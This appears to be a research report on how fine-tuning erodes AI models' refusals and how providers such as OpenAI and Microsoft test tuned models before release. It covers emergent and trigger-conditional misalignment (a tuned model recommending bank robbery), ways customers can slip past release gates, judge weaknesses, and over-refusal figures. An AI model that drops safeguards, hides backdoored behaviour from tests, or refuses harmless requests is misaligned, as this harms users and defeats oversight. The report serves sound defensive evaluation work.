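# Safety testing of customer-tuned models before they are released

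## What fine-tuning can do to a model's refusals

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of examples to adapt its behaviour to a task or style. A law firm might use it to get summaries in its own format, or a shop to get answers that match its returns policy. Several AI companies sell hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads data and the provider trains, stores and runs the resulting model.

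The provider's original model has normally gone through safety training, which teaches it to refuse requests for help with harmful activities such as malware or fraud. Fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when the customer means no harm and the data contain nothing harmful. It can also teach the model harmful behaviour it did not show before. A provider may therefore set up a release gate, a check that the tuned model must pass before the customer can use it.

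### From upload to served model

OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the usual steps. The customer prepares a file of example conversations, each containing a user's message and the answer the customer wants. An example may begin with a system prompt, which gives the developer's standing instructions. Ten examples are enough to start a job, but OpenAI recommends beginning with 50. The customer uploads the file, chooses a model to tune and launches the job, which may take minutes or hours. The customer then receives an identifier for the tuned model and can send it prompts as with any other OpenAI model. OpenAI keeps the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

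Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights so that the customer's answers become more probable. Let θ stand for the original model's weights and Δθ for the change. Each example *i* has a system prompt *s*, a user message *u* and a wanted answer *a*. The job looks for the Δθ that minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

The sum covers only the customer's examples, so this objective does not penalize a change that fits those examples but also makes the model refuse less often on other requests.

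Some services leave the model's original weights unchanged. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes one that uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces computation by training only small added matrices. A job can make several full passes, called epochs, through the customer's file. OpenAI's service saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of every epoch. It keeps the last three, and the customer can use any of them just like the final model. A release gate therefore has to cover these checkpoints too, or block customers from using them.

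OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service: new customers have been unable to create fine-tuning jobs since May 7, 2026, and remaining customers will lose that ability on January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models, which is scheduled for January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Much of the published research used OpenAI's service, but the problem is not limited to OpenAI. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) listed Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as also offering fine-tuning or planning to.

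### Harmless data that weaken refusals

A refusal is an answer that declines to give the help requested. Harmful compliance is giving real help with a harmful request, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests on which the model does so. To measure it, some researchers count only answers that get the worst score on a scale, while others count every answer without a refusal phrase, so figures from different studies are hard to compare. Comparisons within a study, before and after fine-tuning, are more reliable.

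The finding that harmless data can raise this rate goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service, and Meta's openly available Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. The data came from public collections of everyday instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. After one epoch on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly did somewhat less damage to both models.

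The system prompt was the same before and after fine-tuning, so it cannot explain the rise. The damage was uneven, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories. The tuned models stayed competent at ordinary tasks, so a customer who tests the model only on its intended job would probably see nothing wrong.

### Why it happens

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes but tested neither. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier. The other was a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which training the model to be helpful makes it less likely to refuse.

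Later experiments have made the first of these less likely, at least in its simple form. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then used the ordinary procedure to fine-tune it on those answers, which contained little that was new to it. Harmfulness rose far less than it did with the datasets' original answers, and with Dolly it dipped after the first epoch. Training thus seems to do little harm by itself, and most of the damage comes from the content or format of new data.

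In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that the internal states of all 138 tuned models still separated harmful from harmless requests, although most of the models refused less than before.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning can leave a model able to recognise harmful content but disrupt the route from that recognition to a refusal. On their account, a model forms representations of harmful content during its first, general training, and safety training then connects those representations to refusals. This connection depends on a small number of directions in the weights and is weakest in the last layers, where small updates can disrupt it. In their tests, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to raise the share of unsafe answers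 from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and forcing answers to open with refusal-style wording cut unsafe answers by 50% with no new training. Such easy recovery would be unlikely if the model had lost its ability to recognise harmful content.

Guo and colleagues also found evidence against a rival explanation, gradient conflict, which holds that a few unusual examples push the weights in directions that clash with safety. Random examples, and even the ones with the least conflict, did comparable damage. This suggests that providers can't prevent the damage just by finding and removing the unusual examples.

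In *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three small chat models on harmless prompts that the original model tended to refuse, paired with ordinary, harmless answers. The models also became more willing to answer harmful requests, but only when two conditions held. The shift from refusing to answering had to be large, and the prompts had to lack any surface feature that would let the model learn a narrow exception and keep its other refusals. When both conditions held, average harmfulness on a standard set of harmful requests reached between 2.1 and 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 4.6 or more after openly harmful training. An automatic content filter flagged none of the training examples.

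This may matter even for respectable customers. A clinic or a security firm might fine-tune a model because it refuses too many legitimate questions. It is not known whether their training data would meet the two conditions, because the researchers used specially constructed prompts.

The same paper found that ordinary harmless data had very little effect, leaving average harmfulness at 1.0 to 1.1 on that set of requests. This is hard to reconcile with a jump to 85.7%, although the measures and models differ. Wang and colleagues started from finished chat models, whereas Guo and colleagues appear to have done the safety training themselves, and a shorter course of training may be easier to undo. Still, the effect varies a great deal with the model and the data, so a provider has to measure it even when a dataset looks harmless.

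### Narrow harm that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

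*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are harder to spot by skimming the data. Real human-written data were less dangerous than these synthetic sets, producing broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

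The effect still occurs. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to questions outside the training topic in 26.8% of cases. The rate was 34.5% for models fine-tuned on bad financial advice and 27.3% for those fine-tuned on bad sports advice.

The OpenAI study suggests that a model tuned on wrong advice about cars may go on to recommend bank robbery because it has learned to play a bad character, or persona, rather than to make one kind of mistake. The study compared GPT-4o before and after tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. A handful of features had become more active, and one of them corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening that feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the tuned models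 reduced them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, have since found much the same in four open-weight models. When they searched a million web documents for text that matched the features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. The OpenAI researchers found it in models that had never learned to refuse. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that an affected model can still refuse direct harmful requests while misbehaving on open-ended questions, so a release test that counts only refusals could pass it. Some cases are even harder to detect because the model misbehaves only when the prompt resembles the training data, a pattern called conditional misalignment.

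### Harm on purpose

Some customers may want a model that never refuses. Qi and colleagues also tested this case, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples for less than $0.20. The share of its answers that received the worst score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, and the model helped with kinds of harm that the examples did not cover. The Stanford HAI brief, by the same researchers, concludes that such training mostly removes the guardrails from abilities the model already has.

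They then wrote ten examples with no openly harmful text, and these took the rate to 87.3%. OpenAI heard about the results before publication and may have changed its defences since, so the figures describe the service in 2023.

### Where a provider can check

A provider can catch these problems in the training data, during the training run, in the finished model or in live traffic.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic scan of the training data for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content. The job fails if the scan finds material above a set severity. Such scans can't catch much in a dataset like Alpaca, which contains almost nothing harmful. In 2023 they also missed much openly harmful material. Qi and colleagues put 100 harmful answers through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged 21, and the check built into the fine-tuning service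 blocked none of the examples. GPT-4 flagged all 100, so better filters were possible, but it too passed the ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful.

A provider can also monitor the model in use, but only after the customer has it. Microsoft screens prompts and outputs in real time for customers who have content filtering enabled.

This report covers two points at which a provider can test a tuned model before release. During training, the provider can test checkpoints to see whether refusals are weakening. After training, it can test the finished model and withhold it if its answers are bad enough. In their 2023 paper, Qi and colleagues called for providers to test every finished model on a broad set of harmful instructions and withhold any model that fails. They also showed that a customer could evade this test by training the model to misbehave only when the input contains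 a trigger that is absent from the provider's test prompts.

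## What providers check before they release a tuned model

OpenAI and Microsoft both document a release test of the kind that Qi and colleagues called for in 2023. Each company screens the customer's training data, trains the model, tests it for several kinds of harm and withholds the model if too many answers fail. The companies describe the order of these steps and the kinds of harm they look for, but disclose very little about how strict the test is, so customers and regulators can't work out what share of unsafe models it stops.

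### OpenAI's 13 categories

The first check comes before training. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that automated screening of the training file begins when the customer starts a job, rather than at upload. Once a file has passed, the customer can reuse it without waiting again.

When the job finishes, OpenAI assesses the tuned model in 13 categories. Nine of them describe recognisable kinds of content:

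- hate, and hate that also threatens violence
- harassment that also threatens violence
- encouragement of self-harm or instructions for it, and statements by a speaker who intends it
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
- depictions of violence
- advice on how to commit illicit acts, such as shoplifting

OpenAI defines the other four (advice, propaganda, sensitive data and highly sensitive data) only as content that violates its own policies. An outsider can't tell whether wrong medical advice, for example, would count as a failure under "advice". This matters because the OpenAI study of emergent misalignment found that training on such advice can make a model misbehave much more widely.

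Each category has a pass threshold, which OpenAI sets in advance. Let *f<sub>c</sub>* stand for the share of test examples in category *c* that the model fails, and *t<sub>c</sub>* for the threshold. OpenAI blocks the model if

$$f_c > t_c \quad \text{for at least one category } c$$

Good results on hate speech therefore can't make up for bad ones on illicit advice. But a model can get somewhat worse in every category and still pass if it stays under each threshold. OpenAI does not describe comparing the tuned model with the original, so the outcome depends heavily on where it has set the thresholds. For example, the Llama-2 model that Qi and colleagues tuned on Alpaca got the worst score on 16.1% of its answers, so it would pass a threshold of 20% but fail one of 10%.

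If a model fails, a message in the fine-tuning job lists the categories it failed. Customers can also retrieve the results for each category through OpenAI's API, as job events of type `moderation_checks`. OpenAI suggests that customers use these results to decide what to retrain, and refers them to the May 2024 version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, for ideas about additional training data.

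The same 13 categories apply to reinforcement fine-tuning, where the customer supplies a grader, a program that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training file contains prompts and sometimes reference values for the grader, but the model produces the answers during training. A scan of the file doesn't cover those answers, so testing the finished model matters more than in supervised fine-tuning.

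A customer can also pause a reinforcement job, which saves a snapshot of the model. OpenAI puts the snapshot through its normal safety screening before the customer can use it. The company is less explicit about whether it screens the checkpoints that a supervised job saves after each epoch. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company checks all fine-tuned models, which may include these checkpoints, but its guide to supervised fine-tuning describes the test only for the model a completed job produces.

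OpenAI also classifies live requests by risk, but it describes these checks only for GPT-5 and later models. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, it cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5, usually after seven days. OpenAI lists only older models, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, for supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning. These classifiers may therefore never screen requests to a tuned model that has passed its pre-release checks.

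### Microsoft's simulated conversations

Microsoft lets customers fine-tune OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud service. It presented its data check and model check together with GPT-4 fine-tuning. By September 2024, it had added the evaluation of tuned models to its privacy documentation.

The service checks the training data automatically while it imports the customer's file. After training, but before the customer can deploy the model, Microsoft simulates a conversation with it and checks the answers for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. The company says it tests the original models in the same way. If harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate, Microsoft tells the customer which categories of harm it found and advises reviewing the training data before trying again.

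A conversation can in principle draw out harmful answers that a single request would not, because each message can build on the last. Microsoft does not say how long its test conversations are or how many it holds with each model.

The four categories are narrower than OpenAI's. None of them is named for malware, fraud or political campaigning, which were among the areas where Qi and colleagues found tuned models consistently weaker. Microsoft's full definitions may be broader than the names suggest. But anyone judging this check should ask specifically about malware and fraud, because a model could stop refusing such requests and still do well on all four categories.

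Customers can't change the thresholds. Microsoft adds in its transparency note for Azure OpenAI models that the thresholds don't depend on any content controls the customer has set up. A customer who has loosened the filters on live traffic therefore faces the same release test as everyone else.

Microsoft runs the evaluation in a private workspace for that customer, in the same geography as the customer's Azure resource. According to its current privacy documentation, Microsoft logs only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable". This limits how much customer material the company keeps, but it also makes mistakes hard to investigate because the log contains neither the model's answers nor the scores that were compared with the threshold. OpenAI's job events also include results for each category, but nothing more detailed.

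Microsoft also requires safety evaluations when a customer pauses a fine-tuning job on an OpenAI model. According to its fine-tuning instructions, the checkpoint can be deployed only after those evaluations finish. Customers can also choose to have the service deploy a model automatically as soon as training succeeds. The safety evaluation may then be the last check before the model starts answering requests, because the customer need not look at the model first.

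Microsoft doesn't clearly state which models the safety test covers. Its older description names GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, while the current transparency note refers only to "advanced fine-tuned models". A customer who tunes another model on the service can't assume that it went through the same test.

Microsoft says more about a separate safety evaluation that customers can run on their own applications. It uses a fine-tuned GPT-4o model to attack the application and a second GPT-4o model to label the risk in each answer, from very low to high. Each judge is a language model that assesses a particular risk using a written definition from Microsoft. The release gate uses Azure's built-in risk and safety metrics, so its judges are probably similar, but Microsoft does not say the two systems are the same.

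### What the companies leave out

The following table compares what the two companies' descriptions of their gates contain.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | 13, of which four depend on unstated policy details | Four |
| Test prompts | Not stated | Simulated conversation, contents not stated |
| Number of test examples | Not stated | Not stated |
| Judge | Not stated | Azure's risk and safety metrics |
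| Pass thresholds | Set in advance, values not stated | Set in advance, values not stated |
| Error rates | Not stated | Not stated |
| What the customer learns after a failure | Failed categories, with details in the job's events | Failed categories |

The error rates are probably the most serious omission. A gate's detection rate is the share of harmful jobs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless jobs it flags. A provider could estimate both by running the gate on jobs it already knows to be harmful or harmless, but neither company reports doing this in its description of the gate. Without these rates, a pass or a block is only weak evidence about whether a model is safe.

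Customers' reports only hint at what providers check. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer said a dataset had passed and then failed with the same settings, and a reply said OpenAI had since rolled out an update. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained that OpenAI had not explained what makes it reject a training file.

Providers have good reason to keep their test prompts secret, because a customer who knew them could train a model to refuse those prompts and comply with everything else. There is also some reason to hide the exact thresholds, since an attacker could learn from them how much harmful behaviour the gate tolerates. The case for hiding error rates is much weaker, because knowing that a gate catches, say, 80% of harmful jobs would help a customer or regulator a great deal and give an attacker little idea of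 how to get past it.

Neither company states whether its release test includes the system prompt that the customer used in training. Microsoft tells customers to keep using that prompt when they run a tuned chat model, because the model may not perform as expected with a different one. A test that omits the prompt would therefore examine the model under conditions that Microsoft tells customers to avoid, and a model with conditional misalignment could pass.

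Both companies also ask customers to do their own testing. OpenAI advises them to check that the model is suitable for their use, and Microsoft recommends trying it on a variety of inputs and monitoring its outputs. One of Azure's testing tools, Azure OpenAI Evaluation, can measure factual accuracy, text quality and similar properties. It has no metrics for violent, sexual or hateful content or for self-harm, so a customer who runs only that tool won't learn whether the model has become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

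### Company policies and contract terms

Both companies test tuned models against their own rules. OpenAI tests for content that violates its policies, and Microsoft says it bases its evaluation steps on its Responsible AI Standard, together with Azure's content filtering. Neither company cites a legal duty when it describes its test, so a customer can't point to an outside standard and ask whether the test meets it. The law may still require a test.

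Some providers put more of the responsibility on the customer. Thinking Machines Lab runs Tinker, a platform where customers can fine-tune AI models, including models from other companies. Under its *Service Terms of Use* (2026), the company may monitor customers' use and content, by automated or manual review, but does not have to. It also disclaims responsibility to the customer for the creation of tuned models. It can suspend a customer's access for breaking its rules.

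Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) makes customers responsible for complying with rules that forbid many of the uses a pre-release safety test would check for, such as malware, weapons and fraud. It mentions no safety test of tuned models, though the company may run tests that it does not describe there.

The policy also prohibits customers from trying to disable or remove measures built into the models. This may deter customers from deliberately removing a model's refusals, but it does little to prevent the accidental damage that harmless data can cause. Finding such damage requires testing, and under these terms the customer can't assume that the provider will do it.

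Thinking Machines Lab may also let customers download the weights of certain open models, along with their own changes to them. A release gate can do less in that case, because the provider can't withhold the model or undo the training once the customer has the weights. Any test therefore has to come before the download. A determined customer could still avoid the test by tuning the same open model on other machines. But the test would be useful as a warning to customers who mean no harm, and they are the most likely to act on it.

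### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

OpenAI's gate will soon have no new models to test. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out the following timetable:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer create jobs |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer create jobs |
| October 23, 2026 | Scheduled removal of o4-mini and of tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
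| October 31, 2026 | Existing tests on OpenAI's Evals platform due to become read-only |
| November 30, 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of the Evals platform |
| January 6, 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer create jobs |

The October removals particularly affect reinforcement fine-tuning, because OpenAI offered it only for o4-mini. They also affect research. Qi and colleagues ran their best-known experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and nobody will be able to repeat them on OpenAI's service once that model is removed.

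OpenAI recommended Evals to customers for testing their tuned models, and has published instructions for moving to another tool, Promptfoo. Customers who still rely on a tuned model need a replacement for Evals. OpenAI describes a safety test at the end of a training job but none after that, so a model that passed in 2025 may still be in use without OpenAI having tested it again.

Microsoft still offers fine-tuning for some of the same models. In a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) wrote that current customers could continue training both models and that hundreds of customers were using tuned versions.

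The closure also leaves outsiders little time to study OpenAI's gate. To measure the gate's error rates, a research group has to submit its own jobs, and since May only organisations that had already used the service have been able to do so. After January 6 nobody outside the company will be able to submit jobs, so any estimate of how well the gate worked will depend on tests researchers ran before then or figures OpenAI chooses to publish.

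## Choosing the test prompts and judging the answers

OpenAI and Microsoft keep their test prompts private, but researchers have published several fixed test suites, which use the same prompts for every model. A provider can follow their design in a basic release test by giving the tuned model a few hundred harmful requests and some harmless ones, then having a judge model label the answers. The choice of requests, settings and judge can determine whether the model passes.

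### Harmful requests

Many collections of harmful requests cover some subjects much better than others. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared ten such collections and found nearly three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. Their own suite gives every subject equal weight. Its categories are also narrow enough for a provider to drop the ones its policy permits, such as legal advice.

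HEx-PHI, a common test suite, consists of 330 requests that Qi and colleagues wrote in 2023, but some papers use a different version. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes 300 requests in 10 categories. Anyone comparing HEx-PHI scores should check which version each score comes from.

| Suite | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests, 10 in each of 44 categories | 440, plus 8,800 reworded versions |
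| HEx-PHI | Requests for prohibited uses, 30 in each category | 330 originally, 300 in a later version |
| DirectHarm4 | Direct harmful requests, 100 in each of four categories | 400 |
| XSTest | Harmless questions that look harmful, and harmful ones for contrast | 250 and 200 |

The number of requests per category matters if each category has its own pass threshold, as in OpenAI's test. One changed answer moves a category's rate by 10 percentage points if the category has 10 requests, but only by about 3 if it has 30.

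*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) introduced the DirectHarm4 suite because tuned models could behave safely on an older suite, AdvBench, and still give harmful answers to other requests. Its prompts cover four categories that drew out harmful answers more easily, including malware and phishing. The requests are direct and contain no tricks, so a well-aligned original model should refuse them easily. If the tuned model then complies, tuning is the likely cause.

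Rewording requests to get past a model's refusals can make the effect of tuning harder to see. SORRY-Bench rewords each request in 20 ways, including slang, technical vocabulary, persuasion, translation and codes. Xie and colleagues tested eight models on these versions and found that technical vocabulary raised compliance by 8 to 19 percentage points. Persuasion raised GPT-4o's compliance from 30% to at least 82%. A model that complies this often before tuning has little room to get worse, so a provider learns more about the effect of tuning from direct requests. Coded requests can make compliance look low, because most of the models failed to understand them and produced nonsense, which the suite counts as refusal.

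### Harmless look-alikes

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 harmless questions to catch this, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word that has a second, violent meaning, as in killing a Python process. Others ask about video games, historical events or the privacy of fictional characters. The suite also has 200 harmful questions, mostly small edits of the harmless ones, such as replacing "a Python process" with "a person". These check whether the model can tell the two kinds apart, but Röttger and colleagues caution that they are not a comprehensive safety test.

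The researchers sorted answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which covers answers that refuse and then help anyway. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%. For example, it declined to explain how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the questions.

A provider may decide not to block a model for refusing too much, since this mainly hurts the customer. The answers to harmless questions still help in interpreting the answers to harmful ones. If a tuned model refuses both kinds of question or answers them incoherently, its low rate of compliance with the harmful ones is weak evidence that its safety training has survived.

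The judge needs a different instruction for harmless requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave two models harmless requests and found no unsafe answers. But their rubric counted a refusal as safe, so, as they point out, this result can't show whether the models refused too often.

### System prompt and temperature

The system prompt alone can greatly change a model's score. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's system prompt, the share of harmless questions it fully refused fell from 38% to 14%. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo before any tuning received the worst score on between 0% and 5.5% of harmful requests, depending on the system prompt.

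A provider should test with the system prompt from the customer's training data, as Qi and colleagues did. Customers can also leave the prompt out, so it is worth repeating the tests without it.

Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each next word. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word. Qi and colleagues tested at zero, as did Röttger and colleagues, while Xie and colleagues used 0.7.

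A temperature of zero makes answers more repeatable, but it can also make a model malfunction. Latif and colleagues found that VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, often got stuck repeating itself at zero and gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the requests in one suite. At 0.6, it answered about 97% of the requests in a smaller test. High temperatures can also increase the share of unsafe answers. One version of OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers to 3% to 4% of SORRY-Bench requests at temperatures up to 1.0, but to 8.3% at 1.3.

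The best generation setting to test is probably the one customers will use, plus a few others if customers can change it. A stricter option is to look for the worst case. *Preserving Fairness and Safety* generated answers to each request under 49 settings and kept the most harmful answer. The resulting rate shows what a persistent user could obtain, so it is not comparable to a rate from single answers.

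Even with the settings fixed, scores vary between repeated tests, and Fraser and colleagues found surprising variance after trivial changes to the fine-tuning procedure.

### Testing the original model too

Models differ widely in how often they refuse, even before customers tune them. On SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues measured compliance of 30% for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3 70B, but under 10% for Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5. Nearly all the models gave legal advice, which the benchmark counts as compliance. A provider that set a compliance limit of 20% would block GPT-4o even before tuning.

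The provider therefore needs the original model's answers to the same prompts, under the same settings and with the same judge. If *h* is the harmful compliance rate, the change due to tuning is

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}$$

The system prompt has to match as well. Otherwise Δ*h* includes the effect of changing it.

The rates alone can hide changes that cancel out. If the tuned model newly complies with 20 malware requests but newly refuses 20 requests for legal advice, Δ*h* is zero. Comparing the two models request by request would show both changes.

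### Refusal and harmful content

A judge can measure whether the model refused or whether its answer is harmful. For refusal, Xie and colleagues ask whether the answer contains substantial content that directly helps with the request. If so, the answer counts as compliance, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. Any other answer counts as refusal, including one that begins "Sure" and then provides nothing useful.

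Harm judges compare an answer with a list of prohibited content. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used three. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels answers safe or unsafe under a standard list of hazards, and Google's ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, can assess both harm and refusal. The researchers called an answer unsafe when at least two judges flagged it.

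Measures of compliance and harm disagree when a model responds helpfully without saying anything dangerous. Sensible legal advice counts as compliance on SORRY-Bench, but a harm judge may rate it safe. In Latif and colleagues' tests on SORRY-Bench, the suite's own judge rated Claude Sonnet 5 as complying with 18.2% of requests, but a judge that looked for harmful assistance rated only 4.8% of its answers unsafe. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, looked safer on compliance, at 13.1%, but slightly less safe on harm, at 5.7%.

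A release test should probably measure both compliance and harm. If compliance rises while harm stays flat, the customer may have trained the model to answer legitimate questions it used to refuse. The case for withholding the model is much stronger if both rise.

### How far to trust a judge

The usual way to check a judge is to compare its labels with human ones. Raw agreement can mislead, because one label is often much more common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

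$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of answers on which the judge and humans agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance. Of the 7,040 answers that Xie and colleagues labelled by hand, 69.6% were refusals. A judge that called every answer a refusal would agree with the human labels 69.6% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

GPT-4o scored 0.79 on their test set. A much smaller Mistral model, which they had trained on 2,640 of the human labels, scored 0.81 and was over 20 times faster. Searching for refusal phrases scored only 0.37. Llama Guard 2 scored only 0.39, partly because the human labels recorded refusal, while Llama Guard is built to detect harm.

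A judge model with good average agreement can still be unreliable on particular kinds of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that language models were unreliable at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at spotting overt harm such as violence. This is a serious gap for a release test, because training on bad financial advice is one known cause of emergent misalignment. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared safety judges on 35,508 answers to Chinese-language questions and found that none was best on every metric, so switching to a judge that misses less harm may only produce more false alarms.

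Judges also differ in strictness. When Latif and colleagues gave three judges the same answers, Claude Haiku labelled about 23% unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%. All three still ranked the tested models in nearly the same order. A comparison between the original and tuned models should therefore depend less on the choice of judge than either model's score does. Because strictness varies, a pass threshold is valid only for the judge it was set with, so a provider that updates its judge has to set the threshold again.

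Some models used as judges refuse to score certain answers. One version of Claude Opus sometimes declined to score answers about chemical and biological weapons, and Latif and colleagues left those answers out. In a release test, a person should read any answers the judge declines to score, because they may be among the most dangerous.

### When the tuned model stops making sense

These checks on judges mostly used answers from ordinary chat models. A tuned model may write very differently, and Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, examined what happens then. They used LoRA to tune four small models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, on five harmless datasets:

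- Alpaca, which contains general instructions
- GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems with worked solutions
- Science10k, which contains science questions with reasoning
- ARC, which contains multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers
- BoolQ, which contains reading questions with true-or-false answers

The researchers tried four LoRA settings for each pairing of model and dataset, trained for five epochs, and tested every checkpoint. The test had 1,840 harmful questions: the 440 from SORRY-Bench, the 200 harmful ones from XSTest, and two BeaverTails sets of 700 and 500 questions. SORRY-Bench's Mistral judge measured compliance, and Llama Guard 3 measured harm.

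The results for ARC looked alarming at first. For each dataset, the table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard labelled harmful, using the checkpoint that was most accurate at that dataset's task.

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on GSM8K | Tuned on ARC | Tuned on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
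| Qwen 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The researchers read the answers and found that models tuned on ARC and BoolQ often answered the safety questions in the short format of those datasets. One Llama model, asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder, replied only "FALSE". Llama Guard labelled many such replies unsafe, although a single letter or word gives no help in committing a crime. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard's training data probably contained few exchanges like these. They conclude that the unsafe labels reflected a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety.

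A customer who tunes a model to sort support tickets into categories could run into the same problem. The provider might withhold a harmless model, and the customer would search the training data for harmful examples that aren't there.

One remedy is to tell the judge how to treat nonsense. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) tells its judges to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. Three judges voted on each answer, and their majority labels agreed with human labels about 94% of the time. But counting nonsense as safe could let a provider release a model it has not really tested. A model that replies "C" to an open question about malware might still give real help if the request came in the format it was trained on.

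Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity shows how surprising a text is to a language model, in their case the older GPT-2. For an answer of *n* tokens (words or parts of words) *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w<sub>n</sub>*, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

High perplexity suggests incoherent text. Qwen 4B checkpoints with higher perplexity also tended to get higher harm rates from Llama Guard. When perplexity is high, a provider could have someone read the answers before acting on the harm rate. The researchers also suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format of the customer's task.

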